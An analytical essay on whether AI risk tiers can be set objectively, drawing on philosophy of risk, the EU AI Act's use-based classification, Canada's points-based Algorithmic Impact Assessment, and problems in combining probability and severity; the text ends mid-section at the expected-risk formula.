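# Whether AI risk tiers can be assigned objectively or depend on contested value judgements

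## What a risk tier is and what would make one objective

A risk tier is a category of risk with duties, safeguards or prohibitions attached in advance. Legislators, public agencies and companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) use tiers to decide how much scrutiny an AI system gets. The best-known scheme is the European Union's AI Act of 2024. Under the Act, higher risk brings stricter rules, as the *Risk levels* page of the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, explains. Spam filters and computer games are near the bottom and face few rules or none.

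People disagree about whether calling a system "high-risk" reports a finding about the system or expresses a judgement about which harms matter and how much harm is tolerable. If it reports a finding, a company that rejects the label is mistaken, but if it expresses a judgement, the company may have different priorities.

The Act, as published on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines risk as the probability that a harm occurs combined with its severity, which is how bad the harm is if it happens. A cut-off is the line that separates one tier from the next.

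Everyday usage is looser. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five common meanings, and people use several of them when talking about smoking: lung cancer is a risk, smoking is a risk, and the risk of an early death is about 50%. Professional risk analysts mostly use a fourth meaning, the expectation value, which is probability multiplied by a measure of severity. In *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, Hansson (2005) gives the example of 200 deep-sea divers who each face a 0.1% chance of death, so the expected number of deaths is 200 × 0.001, or 0.2. Deaths are a common measure of severity, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a different measure yields a different "risk".

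### The steps behind a tier

To put a system in a tier, somebody has to choose which harms to count, rate their severity, estimate their probability, combine the two, draw the cut-offs and attach duties to each tier. These steps can happen in a different order. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) puts setting decision criteria before the assessment, so a cut-off can exist before anyone has measured anything. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an international research agenda, treats cut-offs as points beyond which somebody must act.

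A tool that ranks job applicants shows what each step needs. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) examines rankings by GritLM, a language model, for real job postings. The data came from an earlier experiment in which Wilson and Caliskan added names that signal Black or white men or women to real résumés, so the candidates in each set were equally qualified.

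Wilson and colleagues chose to count the unequal selection of equally qualified people as the harm, and they named justice, equality and non-discrimination as the values behind that choice. A ranker could also expose applicants' data or screen out everyone with a career gap, and the model's output doesn't determine which of these harms to count. Hansson makes the general point that calling something a risk already means calling it unwanted. A tourist who wants sun talks about the "risk" of rain, while a farmer in a drought talks about the "chance" of the same rain.

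For severity, they used the selection rate of the least-selected group divided by that of the most-selected group. A ratio of 1 means equal treatment, and lower values mean a wider gap. When the model picked the top 50 candidates, the ratio between white men and Black men averaged 0.763, and individual screenings ranged from 0.042 to 1. Anyone with the data can check that arithmetic. No similar calculation can show whether a ratio of 0.763 is worse than, for instance, a leak of applicants' medical records, because the two harms share no unit. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, note that money is a tolerable measure for the right to property but doesn't suit freedom of expression. They think assessors can still rank interferences with rights from lesser to greater, even where no price makes sense.

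Estimating probability requires a decision about which event to count, even though it seems like the safest step. Gasiola and colleagues distinguish the chance that a single interaction with an AI system causes harm from the chance that at least one interaction does so in a year. If a ranker had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing harm each time it ran, and it ran 5,000 times a year with independent results, the chance of at least one harm in the year would be above 99%. An assessor could honestly call the ranker's probability of harm tiny or close to certain, depending on which event they chose.

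Wilson and colleagues took the single screening as their event and measured how often it was discriminatory, which required a threshold for the ratio. They first used the "80% rule", a convention from employment law under which a ratio below 0.8 counts as discriminatory, and 55.4% of screenings fell below it. They then used 0.666, because a split of 20 to 30 is the smallest statistically significant gap in a shortlist of 50. With this threshold, only 20.7% of screenings counted as discriminatory.

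The rankings were the same both times. More data of the same sort would not close the gap either, because the margins of error are narrow (54.1% to 56.7% for the first figure, 19.7% to 21.8% for the second). The authors found no empirical evidence that 0.8 marks unfairness better than 0.7 or 0.9 would. They classify this as epistemic uncertainty, meaning a lack of knowledge that further inquiry could reduce, which seems only partly right. Researchers could find out what happens to applicants at each ratio, such as how much longer they stay out of work, but people could still disagree about whether 0.7 is too low.

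The remaining steps turn these numbers into a tier. Consider a hypothetical rule that puts a ranker in the high tier if more than half of its screenings are discriminatory. This is one way to combine severity and probability. The ratio determines whether a screening counts as discriminatory, and the frequency of such screenings determines the tier. GritLM would be in the high tier under the 0.8 threshold but not under the 0.666 threshold.

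The burden of the duties attached to a tier makes the cut-off still harder to set. Gasiola and colleagues read the AI Act as weighing the protection of rights against the purpose of a system, and then against the burden that regulation puts on regulators, providers (the bodies that develop or market a system) and deployers (the bodies that use it). A regulator could put many rankers in the high tier if that meant a few hours of paperwork, but would have a reason to set the cut-off elsewhere if it meant a year of testing, even though the rankers would be no less dangerous.

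### Three senses of "objective"

Someone who calls a tier objective may mean that it is independent of anyone's values, that different assessors would reproduce it, or that people reached it by an impartial procedure. These three senses matter most for tiers, though the philosopher Heather Douglas (2004), in *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity*, distinguishes eight senses of the word and argues that none reduces to another.

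Independence from values is the most demanding standard of objectivity. Koskinen reports in *Values and Objectivity* that philosophers of science have almost unanimously given it up as a standard for research, partly because whole fields depend on concepts such as health and poverty, which both describe and evaluate. "Discrimination" is surely another such concept. Douglas keeps a narrower rule, which she calls detached objectivity, that nobody may use values in place of evidence. Under this rule, an employer can't treat its wish for a fair ranker as evidence that the ratio is 1.

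Reproducibility is easier to achieve. Two markers using the same answer key will give a multiple-choice test the same score, and two assessors who apply the 80% rule to the same rankings will get the same 55.4%. Douglas calls this procedural objectivity and warns against expecting too much of it. A rigid rule that leaves no judgement to the assessor still contains the judgement of the person who wrote it, in the choice of inputs and especially in the thresholds. Agreement without any rule is more impressive, but like-minded assessors may agree because they share a blind spot.

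A procedure is impartial if no interested party controls it and criticism can change the result. Koskinen sets out four conditions that the philosopher Helen Longino proposed for scientific communities, and they apply fairly well to panels that set tiers. The group must have places to voice criticism, its views must change in response to that criticism, its standards must be public and shared, and wealth or social position must not decide whose views it takes seriously.

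Douglas argues that impartiality, in the sense of taking a balanced position among competing values, is often sensible, but not when racist or sexist values occupy one end of the range. For example, a panel assessing systems that rank job applicants might reasonably seek a compromise between employers who want cheap screening and applicants who want a careful reading, but it has no reason to seek one between people who object to racial discrimination and people who favour it.

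A tier can be objective in one of these senses but not in another. If the company that sells a ranker writes the scoring rule, every assessor may arrive at the same tier even though the procedure is not impartial. Two impartial panels might seek to draw the same line but set it at different values, one at 0.8 and the other at 0.7. Even a value-free question can fail on reproducibility. For example, there is a true answer to how many applicants this tool will reject next year whom a human recruiter would have interviewed, but assessors with thin data will give very different estimates.

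### Context, change and value

Critics of objective tiers often argue that severity, or some other ingredient of risk, is "social". This can mean at least three things: that the property varies with the setting in which people use the system, that society can change it, or that stating it requires a value judgement. Only the third claim conflicts with objectivity in the value-free sense, and neither of the others implies it.

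Hansson observes that the risks of the same technology can differ drastically between organisations with different attitudes to safety. For example, two firms might use identical software to rank job applications. In one, a recruiter reads every application whatever its rank, and in the other the software rejects the bottom 90% unread. The probability of harm differs between the firms, and an inspector could establish the difference by visiting both. The difficulty for a regulator who must assign a tier before knowing where the tool will be used is a lack of information.

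A risk can be a matter of fact even if society can change it. Terje Aven, a professor of risk science, mentions in a University of Stavanger podcast (2025) that commercial aviation has had roughly 0.1 to 0.5 deaths per million flights in recent years. Societies lowered that rate with inspections, training and accident investigations, and could raise it again by neglecting them, but it is still based on a count of deaths. Similarly, a new law could make wrong rejections easier to undo by giving rejected applicants a right to human review, but how hard they are to undo now is a fact about the present law.

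A rough test for the third claim is whether two people who agree on every fact about the ranker, including what later happened to each applicant, could still disagree about a statement without either being misinformed. They could not disagree in this way about "the average ratio is 0.763", but they could about "this is a serious harm", so the second statement contains a value judgement.

A value judgement is contested only where informed and reasonable people disagree about it. Hardly anybody denies that a death is worse than a delayed job offer, so a tier that relied on this comparison would depend on a value judgement, but not a contested one. Anyone who argues that tiers are arbitrary because severity involves values must therefore also show, for each harm, that the value judgement is contested.

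### Objectivist and constructivist views of risk

Risk theorists have debated whether risk itself is objective since well before AI tiers existed. Objectivists hold that risk exists independently of what people think and can be measured. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, describes the model that technological risk analysts use. They treat probabilities as real frequencies or physical tendencies, not degrees of belief, and multiply them by an objective quantity of harm, such as the number of deaths. Researchers then compare the public's fears with this "objective risk".

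Constructivists reply that there is no such thing to compare with. The sociologist Ulrich Beck wrote that risks and perceptions of risk are the same thing, and the psychologist Paul Slovic defended a related position. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology, concluded in 1999 that assessing risk is "necessarily a social and political exercise", even when the method looks technical.

In the University of Stavanger podcast, Aven reads from both Beck and Jasanoff. By separating risk from its assessment, Aven rejects Beck's claim and accepts much of Jasanoff's. Whether an event may happen need not depend on what anyone thinks, but the description of how likely and how bad it would be is a judgement, which social factors influence and scientific procedures can only partly constrain. Wilson and colleagues make the same distinction. This position is reasonable, but it does little to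 help someone who wants objective tiers, because regulators assign tiers based on the description.

Hansson (2010), in *Risk: objective or subjective, facts or values*, concludes that risk involves both facts and values. Hansson finds it untenable to treat risk as only one or the other, and regards both views as failed attempts to simplify a complicated concept.

The case against pure constructivism is that people can fear a risk that does not exist. Grass snakes have no venom, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, so a walker who meets one runs no risk of poisoning, however frightened they are.

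Risks with the same expected number of deaths may not be morally equal, which is a problem for pure objectivism. Hansson compares a 1-in-1,000 chance that 1,000 people die with a 1-in-10 chance that ten people die. Both have an expected value of one death, yet people can have moral reasons to treat one as worse, and those who favour precaution give priority to preventing the large, improbable accident. Multiplying probability by deaths also leaves out the people involved. *Seven Myths of Risk* (Hansson 2000) argues that risks do not just exist, because people take them, run them or impose them on others. It matters whether someone gambles with their own life or with a stranger's to make a fortune.

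An objectivist can reasonably respond by defining "risk" as expected deaths alone and leaving politicians to decide what is acceptable. Hansson partly accepts this, saying that one can arguably call two risks equal in size as long as nobody infers that they are equally acceptable. The definition works for a table of accident statistics, but much less well for a tier, which carries duties and prohibitions and so includes a judgement about acceptability from the start.

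People can still try to be objective about risk. Hermansson (2012), in *Defending the Conception of "Objective Risk"*, argues for keeping that ideal while admitting the value judgements. Hansson sees the main task as identifying which parts of a statement about risk are factual and which are evaluative, and understanding how they combine. The 55.4% figure for GritLM, for example, contains both, though it looks like a plain measurement. The ratios behind it are facts about the rankings, and the 0.8 threshold is a convention about how much inequality is too much.

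## How laws sort AI systems by their use

The AI Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, but a company can usually find its product's tier without estimating either. Legislators listed uses of AI and decided which were intolerable and which needed safeguards, and companies check the lists for their products' uses. Under this use-based classification, the tier depends on what the provider intends people to do with a system, and seldom on any measurement of the system.

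The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. Legislators amended the rules in July 2026, and the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes the new wording.

### Prohibited practices

Article 5 bans some uses of AI outright. The Commission counts nine, including social scoring, scraping images of faces from the internet to build facial recognition databases, and emotion recognition at work.

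Some of the bans include a test of harm. A manipulative system falls under Article 5 only if it materially distorts people's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. An assessor needs evidence about what the system does to people, and must then decide whether the harm is "significant". The ban on social scoring explicitly requires a value judgement, because one of its two triggers is treatment that is "unjustified or disproportionate" to what the person did.

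Other bans have no such test. A company that scrapes faces indiscriminately for a recognition database breaks the law even if nobody is harmed. An employer who uses AI to infer employees' emotions breaks it even if the software is always right, unless it is used for medical or safety reasons. The assessor has a fairly easy factual question to answer, because legislators have already made the hard judgement.

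The rule on live facial recognition by police is the most elaborate. Police may use it in public places only where strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- finding missing people or victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack;
- locating a suspect in a listed serious crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years.

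A court or an independent authority must approve each use beforehand. In an emergency the police can start first and apply within 24 hours, but if the authority refuses, they must stop and delete the data.

The July amendments banned AI that makes realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and AI that makes child sexual abuse material. The European Parliament and Council openly treated the top tier as a value judgement rather than a measurement. In the recitals to the amending regulation, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they describe the practices in Article 5 as harmful, as violations of fundamental rights and as contrary to "certain Union values".

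Under the new bans, however, test results can move a product between tiers, which they can't do for most of the Act's other categories. A provider breaks these bans if it intends its system to make such images, or if it sells one that foreseeably and reproducibly makes them without adequate safeguards. An image generator for advertisers is legal if its filters reliably block this material and illegal if any user can easily get round them.

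### Products that already needed inspection

A system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. The first, in Article 6(1), applies if the system is a product covered by older product-safety law, such as a toy, lift or medical device, or a safety component of one. The product must also need an assessment by an outside body before sale.

Different assessors can easily reach the same tier here, because they can look up whether a product needs outside inspection. The tier also reflects whatever value judgements the drafters of the older laws made when they decided which products a manufacturer could check alone.

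The 2026 amendments narrowed the term "safety component" because legislators thought the old definition risked making more systems high-risk than the danger justified. Software that only improves convenience, efficiency or performance no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. For example, a lift might use AI to decide which car answers a call. If a fault would only make people wait, the software is not a safety component. If a fault could open the doors between floors, which an engineer can determine, the software is a safety component however it is marketed.

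### The list of high-risk uses

The second route, in Article 6(2), is a list in Annex III covering eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only particular uses within each area count. For example, using AI to score an individual's creditworthiness or price their life or health insurance is high-risk, but using it to detect financial fraud or price car insurance is not.

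The Commission can add a use if its risk is at least equal to that of the systems already listed, so the original list sets the standard for additions. Evidence can show that a new use is as dangerous as credit scoring, at least if their harms are comparable, but it can't show that credit scoring belonged on the original list.

The most detailed reading of these rules is in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The compliance company Secure Privacy reports in its guide, *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, that the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. There is no confirmation yet that it has done so, and the final wording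 may differ.

In the draft, the European Commission calls a system's intended purpose the "only relevant determinant" of whether it falls under Annex III. Intended purpose is defined as the use the provider describes in its instructions for use, sales materials, public statements and technical documentation. Two copies of the same software could therefore belong in different tiers if their providers describe them differently.

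Providers could try to avoid a high-risk classification by carefully wording how they describe a system, and the European Commission's draft tries to prevent this. If a provider presents a system as suitable for almost any use and doesn't consistently rule out high-risk ones, the draft treats those high-risk uses as intended, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding recruitment in the terms of service doesn't help a provider whose advertisements show recruiters using the product. A customer who repurposes a low-risk system for a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties.

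These rules make the tier harder to manipulate, but assigning it also takes more judgement. Two inspectors could read the same website and disagree about whether its "overall presentation" promotes the system for hiring.

Some of the draft's examples show how little the technology itself matters. Software that ranks candidates for an employer is high-risk, but software that ranks vacancies for a candidate isn't on the high-risk list, even if it compares the same CVs with the same job descriptions, because the candidate controls it and the employer never sees the result. A system that follows someone through a crowd by their red scarf is outside the biometric categories, even if it works as well as one that matches their gait against a database, because a scarf, unlike a gait, isn't biometric data.

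### The exemption

Some systems on the Annex III list do trivial work. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, and gives four conditions, any one of which is enough:

- the system performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of something a person has already finished;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews the matter;
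- it prepares material for an assessment.

A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability, health or performance at work.

According to the European Commission, a system that meets one of the conditions may count as posing "no significant risk" even though "certain risks might remain", and there is no separate assessment of how risky it is. The conditions describe tasks, and legislators assumed that a system performing one of them would hardly influence the decision and would therefore do little harm. The Commission wants assessors to interpret each condition narrowly with that assumption in mind.

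The assumption is empirical and could be wrong. The Act allows for this by letting the Commission add conditions to the exemption, and requiring it to delete them, where "concrete and reliable evidence" shows the need. Evidence about harm therefore matters much more when officials revise the rule than when a company applies it.

The Commission also denies the narrow procedural exemption to systems that make a "value judgement" about data, such as labelling documents "useful" or "less useful", or giving them a score. Here the term means an evaluation that the software produces, not a judgement about how much harm is acceptable. The boundary is workable because an inspector can check whether a program outputs a score.

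Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify. They must document their reasoning and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can demand the documents, reclassify the system and fine a provider who misclassified it to avoid the rules. The original Act also required providers to include a short summary of their reasoning in the database. The European Parliament and Council deleted that requirement in 2026, so the entry now gives the condition the provider relies on but not the reasoning behind it. Outsiders will find it harder to check whether two providers with similar products reasoned alike.

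### Two recruitment tools

The tool that ranks job applicants, from the earlier example, is high-risk. Ranking CVs by suitability is not in itself a prohibited practice, and the tool is not part of a lift or a toy, but it is on the Annex III list, which names systems that "analyse and filter job applications" and "evaluate candidates". The exemption does not apply because ranking is an evaluation, and the tool almost certainly profiles applicants as well.

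None of the measurements by Wilson and colleagues affected that result, because a ranker that selected every group at the same rate would be in the same tier. The measurements would matter later, when the provider has to examine its data for bias and reduce the risks it finds.

How employers use the ranking also has little effect on the system's tier, although the probability of harm depends on whether a recruiter still reads the low-ranked applications. The European Commission holds that human involvement doesn't affect whether a system falls under Annex III. Human involvement can help show that a task is only procedural or preparatory, but a provider can't avoid the tier by adding a person who may overrule the ranking.

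A drawback of classifying by use is that the tier ignores facts that change the risk. The rule can be defended because a regulator can apply it before anyone has used the product, and because a provider can't promise that its customers will have somebody read the applications.

A tool that only converts CVs into a standard layout works on job applications, so the same entry in Annex III could cover it, but it does not score or recommend candidates. The draft includes a similar example, software that organises information from CVs in a searchable database, which the Commission considers exempt. The draft describes this as a narrow procedural task, which is condition (a), but cites condition (d), which covers preparatory tasks. The slip does not change the tier, but it suggests that even careful readers may give different reasons for the same answer.

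The formatter loses its exemption and becomes high-risk if the provider adds a "match score". It also loses the exemption if the provider builds it into a ranker, because the Commission assesses connected components as one system when their joint output materially influences a decision. But a stand-alone formatter that sometimes drops foreign degrees could keep people from getting interviews and still be exempt, as long as its task remained clerical. Its tier would understate the risk, although assessors could easily reproduce it.

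### Transparency duties and everything else

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are interacting with AI (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). If the company selling the ranker added a chatbot to answer applicants' questions, it would have to disclose that the chatbot is AI. This disclosure tier rests on a modest value judgement that few would contest, that people should know when they are talking to a machine.

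Spam filters and most other software fall into the remaining tier. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, labels this tier "minimal-to-no risk (not regulated)". The label is slightly too strong, because every provider and deployer must still take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, whatever the system's tier.

### When the tiers take effect

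A tier can be in law before its duties apply. The original bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and the two new ones since 2 December 2026. The Article 50 duties took effect on 2 August 2026, though providers of content-generating systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply with one of them. Amendments by the European Parliament and Council delayed the high-risk rules by sixteen months for Annex III uses, to 2 December 2027, and by a year for AI in regulated products, to 2 August 2028.

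Legislators said they delayed the rules because the technical standards and the national bodies that would check compliance were behind schedule, not because anyone had found that rankers were safer than expected. According to European Parliament Research, the standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems.

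The rules also exempt high-risk systems put on the market before the start date, unless their design later changes significantly. Public authorities' systems must still comply by August 2030. A private firm's ranking system that went on sale in November 2027 could therefore avoid duties that apply to an identical product launched two months later.

### Four uses in three jurisdictions

Different countries don't always assign similar tiers, as a comparison of four uses shows. If tiers measured the danger of a technology, one might expect them to be similar across countries.

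South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, lists areas in which AI can count as "high-impact", but it has no category of prohibited AI. The United States has no national tiers for AI systems. It relies on older federal laws that apply whether or not AI is used, and on state and city rules.

| Use | European Union | South Korea | United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hiring | High-risk, with duties from December 2027 | High-impact | No federal AI tier; discrimination law applies, and New York City requires bias audits |
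| Credit scoring | High-risk except for fraud detection, with duties from December 2027 | High-impact, under loan screening | No federal AI tier; rejected borrowers have a right to reasons |
| Emotion recognition at work | Prohibited except for medical or safety reasons | Not named; high-impact if it feeds a listed decision such as hiring | No federal AI tier; a federal law restricts lie detectors |
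| Live facial recognition by police | Prohibited with three exceptions, which are high-risk | High-impact, as biometric analysis for investigation or arrest | No general federal statute; some cities have banned it |

The table would look much the same if Europeans, Koreans and Americans had identical values but differed in other ways, so it isn't enough to show that the tiers record what each society values. Greater concern for privacy among Europeans may still be part of the explanation.

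One reason the EU and the United States sort AI systems differently is that they start from different laws. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an American lender that rejects an applicant must be able to give specific reasons, whether a clerk or a computer made the decision. The lack of an American AI tier for credit scoring is therefore poor evidence that Americans don't mind unexplained refusals. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 stops most private employers from using lie detectors, including devices that analyse stress in the voice. It covers only part of the EU's ban on emotion recognition at work, since software that detects boredom is not a lie detector, but it leaves less for a new AI law to cover.

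EU legislators take other laws into account when they decide how the AI Act applies to a use. When the Commission considers adding a use to Annex III, it must consider how far existing EU law prevents the harm or provides redress. The 2026 amendments also removed machinery from the direct scope of most of the AI Act's high-risk requirements and told the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules. Someone who compared only the AI Act before and after the amendments might wrongly conclude that the EU was no longer concerned about industrial robots.

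Differences between institutions also affect how laws treat AI systems. The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, probably because the EU's member states keep control of national security, not because legislators thought weapons were harmless. For police use of live facial recognition, the Act lets each member state decide whether to authorise the exceptions to its ban, and permits stricter national laws. A country whose judges can approve a search within an hour might sensibly allow one that another country forbids, even if both put the same value on privacy and on finding a kidnapped child.

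The split between national and local government in the United States also means there is no single American judgement to compare with the European one. In 2019, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors barred city departments, including the police, from using facial recognition, while Congress passed no general rule either way.

Legislators can also put the same use in different tiers because they disagree about the facts. In recital 44 of the AI Act, legislators give two reasons for banning emotion recognition at work and in education: serious doubts about its scientific basis, and the imbalance of power in those settings. A Korean legislator who shared all their values but thought the software worked well might see less need for a ban. In that case, better studies of its accuracy could reduce the disagreement.

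Agreement between laws also needs to be treated with caution. The EU and South Korea both single out hiring and lending, which fits the view that almost nobody thinks it trivial to be wrongly denied a job or a loan. But South Korea's parliament passed its law months after the EU had published its own, so the two lists are not independent. Laws that share a concern can also impose different duties. New York City requires employers who use automated hiring tools to publish an annual audit with selection ratios like those that Wilson and colleagues calculated, but it sets no minimum ratio.

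A comparison within one legal system is more informative because it rules out most of these other explanations. In the EU, an employer may not use AI to infer a worker's emotions, but a shop may use the same software on its customers if other laws permit it, although the software counts as high-risk. The courts and legislators are the same, and the software could be equally accurate in both places, so doubts about the science can't explain why only one use is prohibited. A more likely explanation combines the point in the second half of recital 44, that a customer can leave a shop more easily than an employee can leave a job, with a judgement that this difference is important enough to justify a ban.

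## How probability and severity are combined into a score

Most companies can find their tier under the EU's AI Act by checking a list, but Canada's federal government uses a points system. A department that wants software to make or support decisions about members of the public must fill in a questionnaire, and the points from its answers determine the tier.

### Canada's points system

The questionnaire is the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, whose current version dates from May 2026. The Secretariat, which oversees the management of federal departments, asks 65 questions about risk and 41 about safeguards. It weights each question by how much risk it thinks the answer adds or removes. The risk questions fall into six areas:

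| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

The department's score, as a percentage of 169, places the system in one of four risk tiers, called "impact levels". Level I (little to no impact) covers scores up to 25%, Level II (moderate) 26% to 50%, Level III (high) 51% to 75%, and Level IV (very high) 76% and above. Higher levels bring stricter duties, including tougher peer review and more human involvement in decisions.

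A department can earn up to 77 points for safeguards. If it earns at least 80% of them, which takes 62 points, it deducts 15% from its risk score. With fewer points, it deducts nothing.

Suppose a system for deciding benefit claims gets 90 of 169 risk points, or 53%, which puts it in Level III. If the department has 62 safeguard points, the score falls to 76.5, or 45%, and the system moves to Level II, but with 61 points it stays in Level III. The deduction for safeguards can never lower a system by more than one level, and a system that starts above about 90% stays in Level IV whatever its safeguards.

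Officials never have to estimate the probability of a harm. Some questions cover things that could make harm more likely, such as biased training data or an algorithm that is hard to explain, and the points for these are added to the points for severity. If risk were probability times severity, a system that can't hurt anyone would have zero risk however unreliable it was, but when points are added, its unreliability still raises the score. A system with every point available for data and no others would score 33%, and one with every point available for impact and no others would score 31%. Both would be in Level II, although the second could do people serious harm. These are extreme cases, since real systems pick up points in several areas, but they show how much a system's level depends on the weight given to each area.

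The Secretariat has changed the weights and the questions several times. Its officials call the tool a work in progress, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*. Officials used to rate the impacts that a decision "will likely" have on people's rights, health and finances. In *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), this became the impacts it "could have". If a system works well for nearly everyone but very occasionally leaves a family without income, an official could honestly choose "little to no impact" under the old wording and "very high impact" under the new one.

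### An assessment of a hiring tool

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat used an older version of the questionnaire to assess Knockri, a hiring tool it wanted to try. Knockri transcribes applicants' recorded interview answers and scores them for job-relevant behaviours. The Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* put the tool in Level I, with 33 risk points and 37 safeguard points.

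The maximums were lower at the time, at 126 for risk and 46 for safeguards, according to an earlier edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. Knockri's risk score of 33 was 26% of the maximum, just inside Level II. But its safeguard score of 37 was just over 80%, so the Secretariat could deduct 15% from the risk score, and the final score of 28 (22%) put Knockri in Level I. With one safeguard point fewer, it would have missed the deduction and stayed in Level II.

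Knockri got four points for connecting to other IT systems. It got the same number for its effects on applicants' rights, equality, health and economic interests combined, because the officials rated each of these "little to no impact", which is worth one point.

Some of the officials' answers look wrong. They answered "no" when asked whether the system uses personal information as input, but elsewhere in the same document they describe applicants' email addresses and audio recordings as personal information. An auditor could resolve that contradiction. On economic interests, they reasoned that the number of job openings stays the same however an employer selects people, and that many applicants already have jobs. That is a fair point about the labour market as a whole, but the question was about individuals, and an applicant whom the software wrongly marks down may lose a job even though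 someone else gets it.

The officials also rated the effects as reversible because human resources advisers would review every result. That rating helped to justify Level I, which allows decisions "without direct human involvement". The Secretariat did plan to review every applicant in the pilot, and departments have to update an assessment if the system's scope changes, but Level I doesn't require the human review that the rating assumed.

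In the EU, software that evaluates job candidates is high-risk because the law lists it as such. In Canada, the same kind of software was rated in the lowest tier, but an assessor using different weights could have placed it higher on the same facts.

### One bad score or a bad average

Adding up scores lets a good score in one area make up for a bad one elsewhere. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) is designed to prevent this when assessing AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks with some independence. Assessors score an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including its autonomy, how many people it could affect, how long it retains information, how sensitive its data are and whether anyone can undo its actions.

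An agent is high-risk if it scores 3 on any dimension or is fully autonomous, low-risk if it scores 1 on every dimension, and medium-risk otherwise. The paper also calculates an average and says that it helps to separate low from medium. Under these rules it can't, because the average can only reach the cut-off of 1.5 if at least one dimension scores above 1, which already rules out the low tier.

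This scoring method produces some odd comparisons. An agent with one 3 and eleven 1s totals 14 and is in the high tier, while an agent with twelve 2s totals 24 and is in the medium tier. Since "public-facing" counts as a 3 for the scale of potential harm, a chatbot that only gives a museum's opening hours would need the most rigorous controls, including validation by an outside party.

Liu and colleagues accurately describe this as the most risk-averse method. It will rarely miss a dangerous agent that the rubric covers, but it will burden many harmless ones. Canada's method can instead miss dangerous ones, because a terrible answer to one question may barely change the total. More testing of the agents would not show which mistake is worse.

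### What "probability" and "severity" leave open

Gasiola and colleagues argue that "probability", "severity" and "combination" are all ambiguous in the AI Act's definition of risk. They also say that neither the European Commission's original impact assessment nor its later guidelines contained a method for calculating risk.

The distinction between the chance of harm in one interaction and the chance of at least one harm in a year matters most for popular systems. Suppose a chatbot has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a particular harm in each conversation and has ten million conversations a year. If the conversations are independent, the chance of at least one harm that year is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000,000, or about 99.995%.

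Independence is a big assumption, though. Hansson gives the example of two safety valves, each with a 1-in-500 chance of failing in a year. The same careless maintenance could break both, so they could fail together more often than the once in 250,000 years that multiplying the two chances suggests. Conversations with a chatbot are similar because the same model produces all of them. In the extreme case, there is a one-in-a-million chance that the model has a flaw that harms people in every conversation. Over ten million conversations, the expected number of harms is still ten, but almost certainly no one is harmed, and the average comes entirely from the small chance of ten million harms.

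It is also unclear what probability to assign to something that hasn't happened yet. Suppose a provider tests a system 300 times and sees no harm. Here are three defensible estimates of the probability of harm per use:

- 0, the observed frequency;
- about 0.3%, the estimate of a Bayesian who started out regarding every probability as equally likely;
- about 1%, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval.

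Over ten million uses, these estimates imply zero, about 33,000 and about 100,000 harms. Gasiola and colleagues point out that the choice between them depends partly on whether an assessor would rather overestimate or underestimate the danger. The choice also affects how much providers test. If regulators use the observed frequency, a provider with no recorded harms has nothing to gain from another test. If they use the upper end of the interval, 3,000 tests without harm would lower the estimate to about 0.1%, so a provider that trusts its product has a reason to keep testing.

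Severity is harder to measure because it can depend on whose point of view the assessor takes. A family home, for example, may be worth more to its owner than its market price. Harms may also be difficult to trace if a system affects millions of people slightly. Gasiola and colleagues think court rulings could reveal a ranking of rights that have no price, because a court ranks two rights when it decides that one outweighs the other.

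Multiplying probability by severity requires a number for severity, which a ranking of harms as low, medium or high doesn't supply. Suppose one system has a 50% chance of a medium harm and another has a 30% chance of a high one. If low, medium and high are scored 1, 2 and 3, the first system has the higher product (1.0 against 0.9). If they are scored 1, 10 and 100, the second does (30 against 5). Both scales rank the harms in the same order, so somebody has to decide how much worse a high harm is than a medium one.

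### Expected risk and severity-first rules

The most familiar way to combine the two is expected risk, which is the expectation value added up over all the possible harms:

Expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

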